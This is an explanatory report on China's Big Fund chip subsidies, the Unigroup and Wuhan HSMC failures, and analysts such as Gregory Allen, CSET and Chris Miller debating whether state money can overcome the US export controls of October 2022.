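# Gregory Allen and Other Analysts on Whether Chinese Chip Subsidies Can Overcome Export Controls

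## What was the Big Fund, and what went wrong before the 2022 export controls?

The China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, is the Chinese central government's main vehicle for investing in semiconductors. The government set it up in 2014 to make the country less dependent on foreign chips. In the summer of 2022, China's anti-corruption agency began investigating the people who had run it, and on 7 October that year the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Analysts have argued ever since about whether Chinese state money can make up for the lost access. The rules may limit how far China gets in artificial intelligence, or only delay it if the money is enough.

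Gregory Allen published one of the first detailed analyses of the export controls in October 2022, while at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He announced that he was leaving CSIS in its April 2026 podcast episode *The Next Chapter of the AI Policy Podcast*. He is now founder and chief executive of Decision Tree Research, an independent research firm, according to his SEMICON Taiwan speaker biography, *Mr. Gregory Allen*. Chris Miller is an economic historian at Tufts University who wrote *Chip War*. Jordan Schneider runs ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about Chinese technology and policy. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a research group at Georgetown University that relies heavily on Chinese-language documents.

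### How a chip is made, and why AI needs advanced ones

A chip is a small piece of silicon that holds up to billions of transistors, tiny electrical switches wired into circuits. Engineers first design the circuits with specialised software, most of which comes from a few American-based companies. Many firms, including Nvidia, then send the design to another company's fab, a factory that makes chips. A company that makes chips to other firms' designs is called a foundry. The largest foundry is TSMC in Taiwan, and the largest in mainland China is Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC).

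Inside the fab, machines deposit a thin film on a silicon disc called a wafer and coat it with a light-sensitive layer. A lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask, printing the pattern on the coating. Etching machines then cut the pattern into the film underneath, inspection machines look for faults, and the cycle repeats for the next layer. An advanced chip takes dozens of layers and many hundreds of steps over several months. An error in almost any step can ruin the chip, so a company that owns all the right machines may still produce mostly scrap for years. Finally, another plant cuts the wafer into chips, then packages and tests them.

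The industry names each generation of this process, called a node, in nanometres (nm). A smaller number means smaller, more densely packed transistors, though the numbers are now more labels than measurements. Cars and household appliances run mostly on legacy chips, made at 28 nm and above. The most advanced nodes depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. In 2022, only the Dutch company ASML sold these machines, and the Dutch government had not let it ship one to China. This kind of lithography is a chokepoint, a step with so few suppliers that their governments can cut off everybody else.

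AI relies on advanced chips because training a large model takes an enormous number of simple multiplications, many of them done at once. More transistors on a chip allow more multiplications per second, and smaller transistors use less electricity for each one. A developer can connect a larger number of older chips instead, but this takes more power, networking and engineering time. Older chips therefore make AI more expensive but not impossible, and the extra cost grows with the size of the project.

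### How the fund invested

According to the South China Morning Post's *China's state-run semiconductor fund engulfed in scandal*, the Ministry of Finance and China Development Bank Capital, an arm of a state policy bank, founded the Big Fund. State companies such as China Tobacco and China Mobile put in much of the money. The first phase raised 138.72 billion yuan (about $20 billion) and the second, launched in 2019, raised 204.15 billion (about $29 billion), according to China Policy's *the Chip Big Fund is systematically divesting semiconductor holdings* (2026). A third phase followed in 2024.

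The Big Fund is a government guidance fund, so it is supposed to earn a return as well as serve industrial policy. Its manager, Sino IC Capital, bought shares in chip firms to sell later. The first phase was to invest until 2019 and sell down its stakes over the following five years. The stakes were also meant to draw in other investors. Stewart Randall, a consultant writing in TechNode in 2022, put the private capital that followed the first phase at up to 500 billion yuan, several times what the fund itself had invested.

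By Randall's breakdown, the first phase put about 30 billion yuan into expanding foundries, 20 billion into chip designers, 19 billion into memory, 10 billion into packaging and testing, and only 2 billion into chipmaking equipment. The second phase was supposed to invest further up the supply chain, but of the 86.9 billion yuan it had invested by mid-2022, Randall could find only about 500 million that went to equipment. ASML spent about 35 times that on research and development in 2021. In effect, Sino IC Capital was paying for fabs that Chinese companies would fill with foreign equipment, which made sense as long as foreigners kept selling the machines.

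Critics of the fund usually cite how little local companies' share of China's chip market grew, from 15.1% in 2014 to 15.7% in 2019, after five years of Big Fund money. The figures come from the research firm IC Insights and were reported by the South China Morning Post. The government had wanted the share to reach 70% by 2025.

The number probably counts every chip made in China, including those from foreign-owned fabs, since Randall gives a nearly identical 16% for 2021 and describes it as chips manufactured within the country's borders. If so, Chinese firms' own share was lower still. But because the number is a share of a fast-growing market, it doesn't show how much output grew. The number of chips China produced almost doubled over the same five years. Fabs also take years to build and fill, so much of what the first phase paid for could not have affected the statistic by 2019. The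 statistic is good evidence that the fund missed its targets, but much weaker evidence that the money bought nothing.

### Tsinghua Unigroup

The fund's most expensive embarrassment was Tsinghua Unigroup, which Tsinghua University founded in 1988 to commercialise its research. The Wire China reported that in 2009 a property firm owned by Zhao Weiguo, an engineer who had made money in Xinjiang real estate, bought 49% of Unigroup for $21 million. The university kept the rest.

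Zhao took Unigroup into chips by buying companies. According to Xiao Lin in *Zhao Weiguo gets suspended death sentence*, he came across his first target, the phone-chip designer Spreadtrum, while browsing financial websites one night in late 2012. He paid $1.78 billion for it the next year. He then bought Spreadtrum's rival RDA, 51% of Hewlett-Packard's Chinese networking business H3C, and the French component maker Linxens. Unigroup's assets grew from 1.3 billion yuan in 2009 to 297.8 billion in 2019, according to Qin (2025) in the business magazine Caixin, in *Former Tsinghua Unigroup Chairman Zhao Weiguo Receives Suspended Death Sentence*.

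Zhao could not buy the companies he most wanted. Unigroup dropped a $23 billion bid for the American memory maker Micron in 2015, after members of Congress pressed for a security review, and abandoned a plan to buy a $3.8 billion stake in the storage company Western Digital in 2016, when that deal faced the same review process. Zhao also tried to buy into TSMC, whose founder, Morris Chang, reportedly answered, "I'm afraid you can't afford it." But the US government was a bigger obstacle than money. It would not let a Chinese state-backed buyer acquire the industry's leading firms, so Unigroup spent its billions on companies it could still buy.

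Unigroup also spent billions it had borrowed on short terms, although chip investments pay back slowly, if at all. In 2017 it announced some $22 billion of backing from China Development Bank and the Big Fund, but that did not fix the mismatch between short loans and slow returns. The university began selling its stake in 2018. Lenders had treated the university's name as an implicit guarantee, and from March 2019, Qin reported, Unigroup could no longer issue new bonds to repay old ones. It defaulted in November 2020 with debts of more than 200 billion yuan and entered bankruptcy restructuring in July 2021. Zhao fought the rescue in public and in the courts, and lost. A consortium led by two investment firms, JAC Capital and Wise Road Capital, took over the whole company on 11 July 2022.

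### Wuhan Hongxin

Unlike Unigroup, which owned working chip businesses, Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (HSMC) never made a chip for sale. It was one of a wave of local projects that the national campaign prompted, though people often mistakenly cite it as a Big Fund failure. The China Project's *Wuhan Semiconductor stalls amid China's push to develop domestic chipmakers* reported that a Beijing company called Guangliang Lantu held 90% of HSMC and a firm belonging to Wuhan's Dongxihu district government held the other 10%.

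HSMC started in November 2017 with a plan to make 14 nm chips and eventually 7 nm ones, which no mainland company had yet brought to market. None of its founders had worked in semiconductors, according to Randall, but they persuaded a well-known TSMC veteran to become chief executive. The district put in its 200 million yuan of capital. The Beijing owner had promised 1.8 billion yuan but never delivered it, according to corporate records seen by the South China Morning Post. In late 2019 a court froze part of the site over a dispute with an engineering firm.

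On 30 July 2020 the district government admitted, in a routine report on the local economy, that the HSMC project had "a huge funding gap" and might stall at any time. TechNode (2020) noted that officials blamed the pandemic and deleted the report after local media picked it up. Caixin (2020) found that Wuhan's officials had also wrongly boasted that HSMC owned the only machine on the mainland capable of making 7 nm chips. The district took over the company later that year, by which time its former chief executive was calling the job a "nightmare", Leng reported. The company closed in June 2021.

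Accounts of how much money vanished at HSMC in Wuhan differ by a factor of eight. The Diplomat's *What's Driving China's Chip Sector Crackdown?* says the executives absconded after running up debts of $19.6 billion, and The China Project's *Mayhem in China's semiconductor industry as 'chips madmen' are arrested* describes the site as derelict after an investment of 128 billion yuan. These are almost certainly the same figure at different exchange rates, and it is the amount HSMC *planned* to spend. Caixin (2020) reported that, according to the local government's own analysis, 112.3 billion yuan of it had never arrived. The remaining 15.7 billion fits Caixin's later figure of just over 15 billion yuan ($2.19 billion) actually spent. It is unclear how much of this was public money.

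The Wuhan project lost two billion dollars on an empty building, and it was not the only such failure. In 2017 the government of Huaiyin district, in Jiangsu province, put more than 2 billion yuan into a startup called Dehuai Semiconductor, when the district's entire public budget for the year was 2.56 billion. Randall says rooms full of politicians made such decisions, crowding out the views of the one or two industry experts present.

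### What the same money built

According to Randall's figures, SMIC's Beijing and Shanghai subsidiaries received 16.7 billion yuan from the first phase. By 2022 SMIC was experimenting with simple 7 nm chips. It had no extreme ultraviolet machines, so it used multi-patterning, printing one fine layer in several passes on an older machine. The method works, but each extra pass takes time and adds a chance of error.

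Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), which makes the flash memory that phones and computers use for storage, got between 13.5 and 19 billion yuan. Randall judged that it was becoming a respectable competitor to the established memory makers Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix. Zhao's Unigroup founded YMTC in 2016, and YMTC kept operating through its parent's bankruptcy, so the Big Fund's worst investment and arguably its best were in the same conglomerate.

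### The investigations of 2022

The first arrest, which drew little notice, came in November 2021, when the authorities detained Gao Songtao, a former vice-president of Sino IC Capital. In mid-July 2022 the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, the Communist Party's anti-corruption agency, announced that it was investigating Lu Jun, who had headed Sino IC Capital from 2014 to 2020. Zhao Weiguo was taken into custody on 16 July, five days after Unigroup's new owners took over. At the end of the month the agency said it was also investigating Ding Wenwu, the Big Fund's former president, and Xiao Yaqing, the serving minister of industry and information technology. By 10 August it had opened cases against at least six current and former executives of the Big Fund and Sino IC Capital, according to Caixin's *Five Things to Know About China's Scandal-Struck Chip Industry 'Big Fund'* (2022).

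The announcements contained almost no detail. The agency said the executives were suspected of "serious violations of discipline and laws", the stock phrase for corruption, but left out "serious" for Xiao. It did not link the cases to one another, and analysts have interpreted the arrests differently.

Xiao lost his party membership and his post in December 2022, and the agency demoted him and asked him to retire, according to China Daily's *Ex-minister expelled from Party, dismissed from post* (2022). Cao's *Former China chip fund executive expelled from Communist Party for bribery, graft* reported that the party expelled Lu in January 2023 for taking bribes, embezzling funds and abusing his power, and that he had bought and decorated company properties for his own enjoyment. Neither Lu nor Ding is known to have been convicted, and in 2026 China Policy described both as still awaiting trial.

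Zhao pleaded guilty in 2023, and on 14 May 2025 a court in Jilin province sentenced him to death with a two-year reprieve, a sentence that in practice usually becomes life imprisonment. *Chip-making company head sentenced to death for embezzlement* (Cui, 2025) reports the court's findings that Zhao had let an associate's company cheaply buy properties that Unigroup should have bought (470 million yuan), steered profitable business and overpriced construction contracts to associates (890 million), and had a listed company lease out projects below market value (46 million). That comes to about 1.4 billion yuan, less than 1% of what Unigroup owed when it defaulted. The theft did not cause the bankruptcy, and an honest chairman who took on as much short-term debt would probably have bankrupted the company too.

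### The controls of 7 October 2022

The US Commerce Department issued its new rules on October 7, 2022, about ten weeks after Ding's detention. They required a licence, which officials would normally refuse, to sell AI chips above a set level of performance to China, including chips made abroad with American technology or design software. They restricted chipmaking equipment for Chinese fabs working at or beyond certain thresholds (roughly 16 nm for the most advanced type of logic chip, with separate limits for memory), and components for China's own equipment makers. They also barred Americans from helping such fabs without a licence. The rules came too late to have caused the arrests or the even earlier failures in Wuhan and at Unigroup. But China already faced some restrictions before then. Washington had cut Huawei off from advanced foundries in 2020, and SMIC was already doing without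 ASML's best machines, so the fund's early record does not show what Chinese money could have achieved in an open market.

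## Why did Gregory Allen argue that more money would not beat the controls?

Allen wrote two reports on the October 7 controls, and only the second deals with subsidies. The first, CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, came out on 11 October 2022 and doesn't mention the Big Fund or the arrests. In it, Allen explains why China would find the controls hard to get around and responds to critics who thought the controls would end up helping Chinese chip companies.

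### Four restrictions

Weeks before the October rules, Washington had told the American chip designers Nvidia and AMD to stop selling China their best AI chips. Critics pointed out that Chinese designers were losing customers to Nvidia's better chips and had too few left to improve their own. They argued that a ban would give Chinese designers Nvidia's customers, and so the revenue to catch up. Allen thought they would be right if the ban were the whole policy. But the October rules added three more restrictions, which made it much harder for Chinese firms to benefit from the extra business.

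The controls barred Chinese AI companies from buying Nvidia chips that could do at least 300 trillion operations a second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. A company could ask a Chinese firm to design a similar chip, but the rules restricted the American design software that firm would want. If the designer used a pirated or older copy, foreign foundries still weren't allowed to make the chip, because the rules applied abroad too. Chinese foundries couldn't get American machines for making advanced chips, or the spare parts and visiting engineers that kept their existing machines running. A Chinese toolmaker trying to replace those machines couldn't get American components. Allen wrote that it would be starting from scratch against seven decades of accumulated American work. He considered equipment by far the most durable of the American advantages, and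 CSET researchers had singled it out before him.

The restriction on design looks like the loosest of the four. In 2022 it applied to about 28 blacklisted organisations and to anyone designing the most powerful chips. Allen complained that Cambricon, a leading Chinese designer of AI chips, was not yet on the blacklist. Randall wrote in TechNode's *China's chip design progress in 2025* (2025) that most of the AI chip designers he spoke to at China's main chip design exhibition that year admitted to using TSMC or American design software.

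Nvidia also has some protection that doesn't depend on any government. AI developers have built their programs on its CUDA software, and a customer who leaves has to solve many hard problems again. Li (2026), in *China's IC design boom nears CNY1 trillion*, counted CUDA among the limits on Chinese chip designers even as their combined sales approached a trillion yuan.

In his first report, Allen wrote only briefly about money and did not yet explain why it would fail. He wrote that Washington believed China would spend hundreds of billions of dollars to free itself from American chip technology, and that only all four restrictions together would work against such an effort.

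### The ZTE sanctions of 2018

Allen addressed that question in *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*, a 2023 CSIS report based on dozens of interviews with industry executives and officials. The report starts with another common objection to the controls, that they would provoke China into building its own chip industry. Allen answered that China's leaders had already decided in April 2018 to build one, because of what happened to ZTE.

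ZTE was then China's second-largest maker of telecommunications equipment. It had illegally sold Iran equipment containing American chips, pleaded guilty in 2017, and then broken the terms of its settlement. The United States banned it from buying American chips, its production stopped, and within months it was close to bankruptcy. President Trump rescued it at Xi Jinping's personal request.

That July, a newspaper run by China's science ministry began listing 35 technologies that foreigners could cut off, seven of them in semiconductors. The government renewed the Big Fund the next year, and in 2020 it exempted some chip firms from tax for up to ten years. Chinese companies meanwhile stockpiled chips and machines. One American official told Allen's team that even before the controls, "on a scale of one to ten, China was already an eleven".

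Allen's argument is more convincing about what Chinese leaders wanted than about where the money went. He wrote that after ZTE the subsidies shifted from the most profitable opportunities to removing chokepoints. But the Big Fund's second phase had put very little into chipmaking equipment, the most important chokepoint. China could still try much harder, and the controls gave it a reason to.

### The argument about subsidies

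Allen's case that more money would not solve China's problem has five premises:

1. Officials don't know which firms will turn a subsidy into better technology.
2. Firms with political connections capture much of the money.
3. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan overcame both problems through export discipline, meaning that they gave state support to firms that succeeded in selling abroad.
4. The controls put export discipline out of reach for China's advanced chipmakers.
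5. An advanced fab needs every kind of machine at once, so a Chinese breakthrough in one of them is worth very little.

Allen concluded that extra money would do little good at this scale and was "more likely to enrich corrupt officials than to produce leading firms".

There is decent evidence that Chinese officials are bad at choosing which companies to subsidize. Branstetter, Li and Ren studied the direct subsidies that companies listed on China's stock exchanges reported between 2007 and 2018. The money tended to go to firms that were larger and more profitable but less productive, and firms that received more had slower productivity growth afterwards. Even subsidies labelled as support for research had no measurable benefit. But the study covers all industries, not just chipmaking, and it looks at grants rather than share purchases like the Big Fund's. A government that wants to replace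 foreign suppliers may also have good reason to fund firms that are behind, since they may be the only domestic ones.

The term "export discipline" comes from Joe Studwell's 2013 book *How Asia Works*. Batson (2019), in *Rediscovering the importance of export discipline*, quotes Studwell's claim that it was by far the most important reason why north-east Asian countries built successful manufacturers and south-east Asian ones did not. Studwell said in the Lowy Institute's *How Asia Works part II* that South Korea's military ruler, Park Chung Hee, made firms report their exports to the government every month. Export sales give officials a way to assess a chipmaker even if they can't judge its chips, because foreign customers don't care about the chairman's connections. Allen added that foreign customers with high standards teach their suppliers how to improve.

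Not everyone accepts this history. The economics blog Noahpinion, in *What Studwell got wrong*, praises the book but warns that its ideas are hard to verify as a whole. The economist Pinelopi Goldberg (2024) offers a different explanation for chips, arguing that Taiwan's and South Korea's policies succeeded because knowledge flowed in from other countries, and that China's had not, because government support alone can't guarantee success. If she is right, losing export customers matters less than Allen thought, but his conclusion may still hold because the controls also stop American, Japanese and Dutch firms from sharing their expertise.

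Allen gave several examples of foreign customers turning away from Chinese chipmakers. Apple had been about to buy YMTC's memory chips for iPhones but cancelled after the controls. Qualcomm, which provided about 20% of SMIC's revenue, was reportedly considering whether to drop it, and Dell planned to stop buying Chinese chips by 2024. Chinese toolmakers had almost no chance of finding foreign customers, since Washington had blacklisted most of the advanced toolmakers.

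However, China never had much export discipline to lose. Allen explained that its export boom came after it joined the World Trade Organization, which bans export subsidies, and that it relied more on foreign companies building factories in China. Unigroup and the Wuhan project also failed before October 2022, when Chinese chip firms were much freer to sell abroad. Their failures support Allen's first two premises but can't show how much harm the loss of foreign customers would add.

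### China's home market and electric cars

Allen gave two reasons why the waste might not matter so much. The first was that China's market is large enough to support several big firms, so a Chinese chipmaker might reach a sufficient scale without exporting, which South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers could not do. The second was that competition among Chinese internet companies had been fierce enough to weed out weak ones, even with hardly any foreign rivals.

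He thought this was possible but riskier and more expensive, partly because some of the demand in China's home market comes from foreign companies. In 2019, according to industry figures he cites, factories in China assembled devices containing 35% of the world's chips by value, while device makers headquartered in China accounted for only 26%. So at least a quarter of the chips put into devices in China were for foreign companies, which could tell their suppliers to avoid Chinese chips.

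His other example was electric cars. China had wasted "astonishing sums" on them too, but it had ended up with BYD, which was overtaking Tesla. Officials presumably found it no easier to pick good carmakers than good chipmakers, and connected firms had the same reasons to chase subsidies, yet the industry succeeded. Chips are different because several governments are trying to deny China the machines to make them, so Allen's argument depends mostly on his claim that a fab needs all of its machines at once.

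### Every machine at once

Allen compared a fab to an airliner, which can't fly without wings, engines, electronics and landing gear. Before the controls, a Chinese toolmaker could get good at etching while fabs bought their lithography machines abroad. He argued that under the controls, China has to replace every restricted machine before it can make advanced chips, and that until then a Chinese etching machine for those chips has no fab to go into.

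Chinese toolmakers also need customers, because toolmakers improve their machines by watching fabs use them. Fabs making legacy chips could give them that experience, but those fabs could still legally buy better foreign machines. The executives Allen's team interviewed expected Chinese toolmakers to supply most new equipment for chips at 90 nm and above, but doubted they could supply even 5% of the market at 28 nm within three years.

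Suppose, to use invented numbers, that China has to clear six independent hurdles and has a 70% chance at each. Its chance of clearing all six is 0.7 to the sixth power, or about 12%. If the government pays for a second attempt at one hurdle, also with a 70% chance, the total rises only to 15%. If it pays for a second attempt at all six, the chance at each rises to 91% and the total to 57%. So spending on one favourite adds very little, as Allen thought, but spending on everything at once can help a lot, as long as there are engineers to make the attempts. If he is right about the machines, China will waste a lot of money and time, but it won't necessarily fail.

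The calculation also wrongly assumes that China starts with nothing. In his first report Allen described China as "buying everything it can from the store before it closes", and admitted that the effects of this hoarding were not yet clear. If a fab already owned foreign machines for two of the six steps, it would need only four successes, and its overall chance would double to 24%. The machines would still wear out, and repairs would be difficult without the manufacturers' help. But Allen's interviewees described Chinese fabs where the same workers ran foreign and Chinese machines side by side, then told the Chinese toolmakers what to fix, so stockpiled machines can also help China to develop replacements.

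Fabs can also push older machines further than their makers intended. SMIC was doing this with its experimental 7 nm chips in 2022, which is hard to reconcile with Allen's claim that China had to become self-sufficient before it could make any chips more advanced than the 16 nm limit. Later in 2023, Huawei began selling a 5G phone with a processor made by SMIC, as CSIS reported.

The hurdles are also linked. Allen cites Lu Feng, a professor at Peking University, who wanted China to stop chasing individual technologies and connect its firms along the whole supply chain. Researchers at IGCC, a University of California institute, describe how subsidies can help connect them. Subsidised fabs buy more Chinese machines and materials, so their suppliers expand and learn to produce more cheaply, which lowers the fabs' costs. The researchers also found plenty of waste, with local governments backing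 rival firms that would not survive nationally.

Design software is a small example of such linking. Allen noted in 2023 that Huawei and its partners had announced software for designing chips at 14 nm and above. By November 2026, Huawei had connected programs from several Chinese developers and tested them together on a real chip project, according to TechNode's *Huawei connects Chinese chip-design tools in real-world project* (2026).

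### How good was his evidence?

Allen wrote that 3,470 Chinese chip companies closed in the first eight months of 2022, against 1,397 in all of 2020. He gave this number straight after writing that most of the "winners" the government picks go bankrupt, but it has almost nothing to do with those winners. It comes from Qichacha, a Chinese business database, and Cao explains in *Tech war* that it includes any firm with the Chinese word for "chip" in its name, brands or operations. China had gained 23,100 such firms in 2020 and another 47,400 in 2021. By early 2023 there were more than 170,000, according to *Over 5,700 Chip Companies Out of Business in China in 2022* (Zou, 2023), so the closures came to roughly 2% of the total.

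Most of these firms can't have been serious chip companies. JW Insights' *Top 10 news in China's semiconductor industry in 2022* (2022) reported that a trade association counted only 3,243 chip designers in China that year, up 15.4%. That was fewer than the number of "chip companies" that had supposedly closed by August. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, blamed the closures on "fake tech companies" that had rushed in for easy funding. The next year the database recorded about 10,900 closures, but also 65,700 new firms, according to TMTPost's *Over 10,000 Chinese Chip Companies Closed in YTD* (2023). A firm that cancels its registration may not have gone bankrupt, and may never have received a subsidy. The closures are therefore evidence of a speculative rush into chips, but very little evidence of how well the state chose.

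The arrests suggest that people stole, but theft did not bankrupt Unigroup. The arrests might even have improved the use of later subsidies. Fang, Lerner, Wu and Zhang, whose study is summarised in SCCEI's *How Anticorruption Enforcement Shapes R&D Subsidies and Firm Innovation in China*, examined the removal of 42 senior provincial officials for corruption between 2012 and 2018. Before the removals, a firm's spending on entertainment and travel, which the researchers used as a sign of corruption, predicted its research subsidies better than its record of turning research into patents did. Afterwards, merit counted for more, and subsidies led to more new patents. In provinces that kept their officials, fear of arrest reduced corruption but did not make officials choose better firms. These were local research grants, so the Big Fund might not have improved in the same way. Still, the arrests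 of 2022 are weak evidence that the next round of money would also be wasted.

Allen's last piece of evidence is a remark by an unnamed American official that Chinese chip subsidies "were already past the limit of what the industry could productively absorb". The official worked for the government that wrote the controls, and Allen gives no figures to support the remark. It is partly plausible, because money can't quickly produce experienced engineers. Randall described Chinese chip design companies bidding against each other for the same people, at wages many of the companies could not afford. But toolmakers had received so little from the Big Fund that it is hard to believe they were near the limit. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024) also found, in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, that China's total support for chips was substantial but in line with that of other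 countries, once they allowed for the size of its market.

### The weakest part of the policy

Allen was much more confident that the controls would hold back China's chipmakers than that they would hold back its AI. At the end of his 2023 report, he called the policy's main purpose, "blunting China's military adoption of AI technology", its weakest link. Chinese companies don't need Chinese chips to train models if they can still use American ones.

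Smuggling was one way around the controls. AI chips are easier to smuggle than chipmaking machines, which are huge and need constant help from their makers. Allen (2023), in *China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies*, told a congressional commission that China evaded the controls most flagrantly on AI chips, and that it "too often succeeds". His evidence was thin, since he acknowledged in the CSIS report that nobody had yet reported a confirmed case of AI chip smuggling under the new rules. He also thought smuggling enough chips to train a large model would be slow. But he had little faith in the agency that was supposed to prevent it, the Commerce Department's export control bureau. In TIME's *China Is Striking Back in the Tech War With the U.S* (2023), he wrote that the bureau had fewer than 600 employees to oversee trillions of dollars of trade, and that its analysts worked mostly with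 Google searches and Excel.

Chinese companies also had legal ways to use banned chips. The rules depended on where a chip went, not who owned it, so a Chinese firm could, for example, put the chips in a data centre in India and let its programmers in China use them over the internet. Allen had warned about overseas subsidiaries in his first report, and by 2023 he wrote that Chinese firms were renting computing power this way.

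The simplest option was to buy a slightly different chip. Because the ban applied only to chips that exceeded both limits, Nvidia slowed the connections on its best chips and kept selling them to China. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimated that this reduced overall performance by less than 10%. In 2022 Allen had expected the fixed limits to leave China further behind every year as chips elsewhere improved. But six months into the policy, well-funded Chinese AI companies could still legally buy something close to the best chips.

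## What did CSET, Chris Miller and Jordan Schneider conclude from the same record?

Allen's argument depends partly on China wasting its subsidies. CSET researchers Khan and Flynn (2020) had already argued for equipment controls without assuming such waste, in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*. They thought Chinese subsidies might eventually pay for state-of-the-art fabs, but only if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands kept selling China the machines, so they wanted to stop those sales.

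### Khan and Flynn's argument

In 2019, 94 chipmakers ran or planned fabs for chips at 180 nm or smaller, but only 12 did so at 16 nm and three at 5 nm. A state-of-the-art fab cost more than $10 billion and needed enormous sales to pay for itself, so the market could support very few. Khan and Flynn expected any Chinese fab that reached the state of the art to take business from American, Taiwanese or South Korean fabs.

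Khan and Flynn calculated that between 2014 and 2018 SMIC received state support worth over 40% of its revenue, while Intel, TSMC and Samsung got between 1% and 3%. But those companies were so much larger that each received about as much as SMIC, roughly $6 billion. China's central government had allocated $18.8 billion to the whole chip industry by 2018, and TSMC alone was investing $34 billion in new fabs. Khan and Flynn did think China's methods were inefficient, because China relied on cheap loans and share purchases, and state-owned companies financed that way had a poor record. Even so, SMIC had reached 14 nm, with help from stolen Taiwanese technology and perhaps a thousand engineers hired from Taiwan. On these figures, China may have been spending too little on fabs to catch up, whereas the American official Allen quoted thought it was already spending more than the industry could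 use.

Equipment makes up as much as 80% of the cost of building a fab, though an American industry group put it at 57%. Companies from the three countries held over 90% of the equipment market, and Chinese companies made about 2% of the world's machines, so a bigger subsidy for a Chinese fab mostly went to foreign machines. Khan and Flynn gave four reasons why China would struggle to make its own machines: central planners allocate money badly, experienced engineers are scarce, the machines are extremely complex, and the leading firms have a long head start. The Big Fund would still have faced the last three problems if it had been run honestly and competently.

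Khan and Flynn wanted the three countries to stop selling China lithography machines that could make chips at 45 nm or below, and other equipment whose supply those countries dominated. They assumed that Chinese fabs could not keep their existing machines running for long without the manufacturers' repair services, so China would gradually lose all its capacity at 45 nm and below. Its share of world chipmaking capacity would fall from 15.2% to 10.6% measured in wafers, and from 3% to 0.2% measured in transistors. These figures imply that less than a third of China's wafer capacity was producing over nine-tenths of its transistors, which is probably an exaggeration, because Khan and Flynn treated every site as if it made only its most advanced chips, even when those chips were only planned.

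Their best evidence about repairs came from Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory company with a new $6 billion fab. When the United States restricted sales to it in 2018, American and Dutch toolmakers immediately withdrew their staff, and Jinhua halted operations. But Jinhua was still installing its machines, and a fab whose own technicians had run the same equipment for years might last much longer.

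Washington never tried the policy Khan and Flynn proposed. The October 7 controls set the limit for logic chips at roughly 16 nm, so Chinese fabs could still buy machines for much of the capacity Khan and Flynn had wanted to close. They also banned the best AI chips at the same time as the equipment. Khan and Flynn had warned that restricting chips might be a mistake until the equipment controls had worked, because Chinese fabs could win the lost business. Allen thought the equipment controls would keep Chinese fabs from winning that business from the start.

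### What CSET found about toolmakers

A year later, CSET researchers wrote that catching up in chipmaking equipment would be hard but "not impossible" for a country with China's resources and political will. They listed five things that could speed it up: foreign components, subsidies, copied designs, engineers returning from foreign toolmakers, and fabs willing to test Chinese machines. They thought China's toolmakers would probably get more money than they could use efficiently, which agrees with Allen's unnamed official. But only about 1,100 Chinese nationals worked for toolmakers abroad, and few of them went home. Chinese toolmakers had also struggled to find fabs that would put up with unfinished machines and help improve them.

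The October 7 controls took away American components and expertise, but they gave Chinese fabs a strong reason to work with local toolmakers. In *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive* (2025), Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen of CSET found that Chinese companies' share of the world market grew from 2% in 2019 to 7% in 2024 for deposition machines, and from under 3% to almost 9% for etching and cleaning machines. They concluded that China's investments and acquisitions "can lead to real gains", and that the controls had almost certainly increased demand for Chinese machines.

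Lithography was the exception, as China's share barely moved. China's main supplier had only 4% of the market even for an older type of machine used to make legacy chips. CSET repeated the analysis in 2026 with another year of data and found that China had made further gains in deposition and etching, but that lithography was still one of its weakest areas.

These figures measure sales, so they don't show how good the machines are. A Chinese fab that can't get an American machine may buy a worse local one. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* also points out that China was supporting its toolmakers before the controls, and that it made the most progress in sectors where no controls applied. CSET's explanation could still be right, because a fab manager might buy Chinese machines even where foreign ones are legal, in case Washington restricts those next.

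Khan and Flynn had called China's prospects of making all its own equipment "bleak". The later figures are better than that word suggests, but they don't refute the prediction, because China still can't replace foreign lithography. The figures also fit Allen's claim that a fab needs every machine at once, although Chinese toolmakers have evidently found customers without waiting for a Chinese lithography machine.

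### Are guidance funds better than what came before?

CSET also studied government guidance funds, the category that includes the Big Fund. *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021) drew on hundreds of Chinese documents, including government audits, interviews and press reports. By early 2020, China had 1,741 guidance funds. Together they aimed to raise 11 trillion yuan ($1.55 trillion) but had raised 4.76 trillion, so the announced targets added up to more than twice the real amount.

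The audits describe a great deal of waste. In 2018 national auditors checked a sample of provincial venture capital funds and found that one in six had never invested in anything. Auditors in Shandong found that funds had put nearly 2 billion yuan into loans, asset management products and the like. In Dalian, 11 of the 15 projects backed by one fund fell short of expectations, and eight ended up in court. Many guidance funds were supposed to help young companies, but only about a quarter of the funds' investments went to companies at the seed or start-up stage.

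These findings fit Allen's view, but Luong and colleagues still thought guidance funds were very likely better than older methods such as direct state ownership or cash handouts to favoured companies. A fund can hire professional managers, and outside investors with money at stake have a reason to watch them. Some funds had ended bad partnerships or relaxed rules that forced them to invest locally. Allen was judging whether Chinese officials could choose good chip companies at all. Luong and colleagues were asking whether officials now chose better than before, which could be true even if Allen is right.

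Luong and colleagues quote a Chinese commentator, Jiang Liang, who wrote that no private capital had joined the Big Fund's first phase. The private investors Randall counted put money into the industry after the fund did, so they had no say in how the fund was run. A former senior official said state-owned companies liked guidance funds because, if a fund lost their money, they could say they had been following government policy.

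### Miller on waste and legacy chips

Like Allen, Miller has a low opinion of Unigroup. He told The Wire China that it "threw money around in this extraordinarily wild and reckless fashion". In *Chip War*, he quotes Zhao's prediction that mergers between large American and Chinese companies were "bound to happen". Zhao said people should judge such mergers as business, not politics, but American politicians disagreed.

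However, Miller thinks wasteful subsidies can still do harm. In *Foundational Chips*, written testimony to the House Select Committee on the CCP in 2024, he said that China's chip subsidies had been "riddled with fraud" and that many of its new fabs might never make a profit. He also said that the subsidies made Chinese firms highly likely to win a larger share of the market for standard legacy chips.

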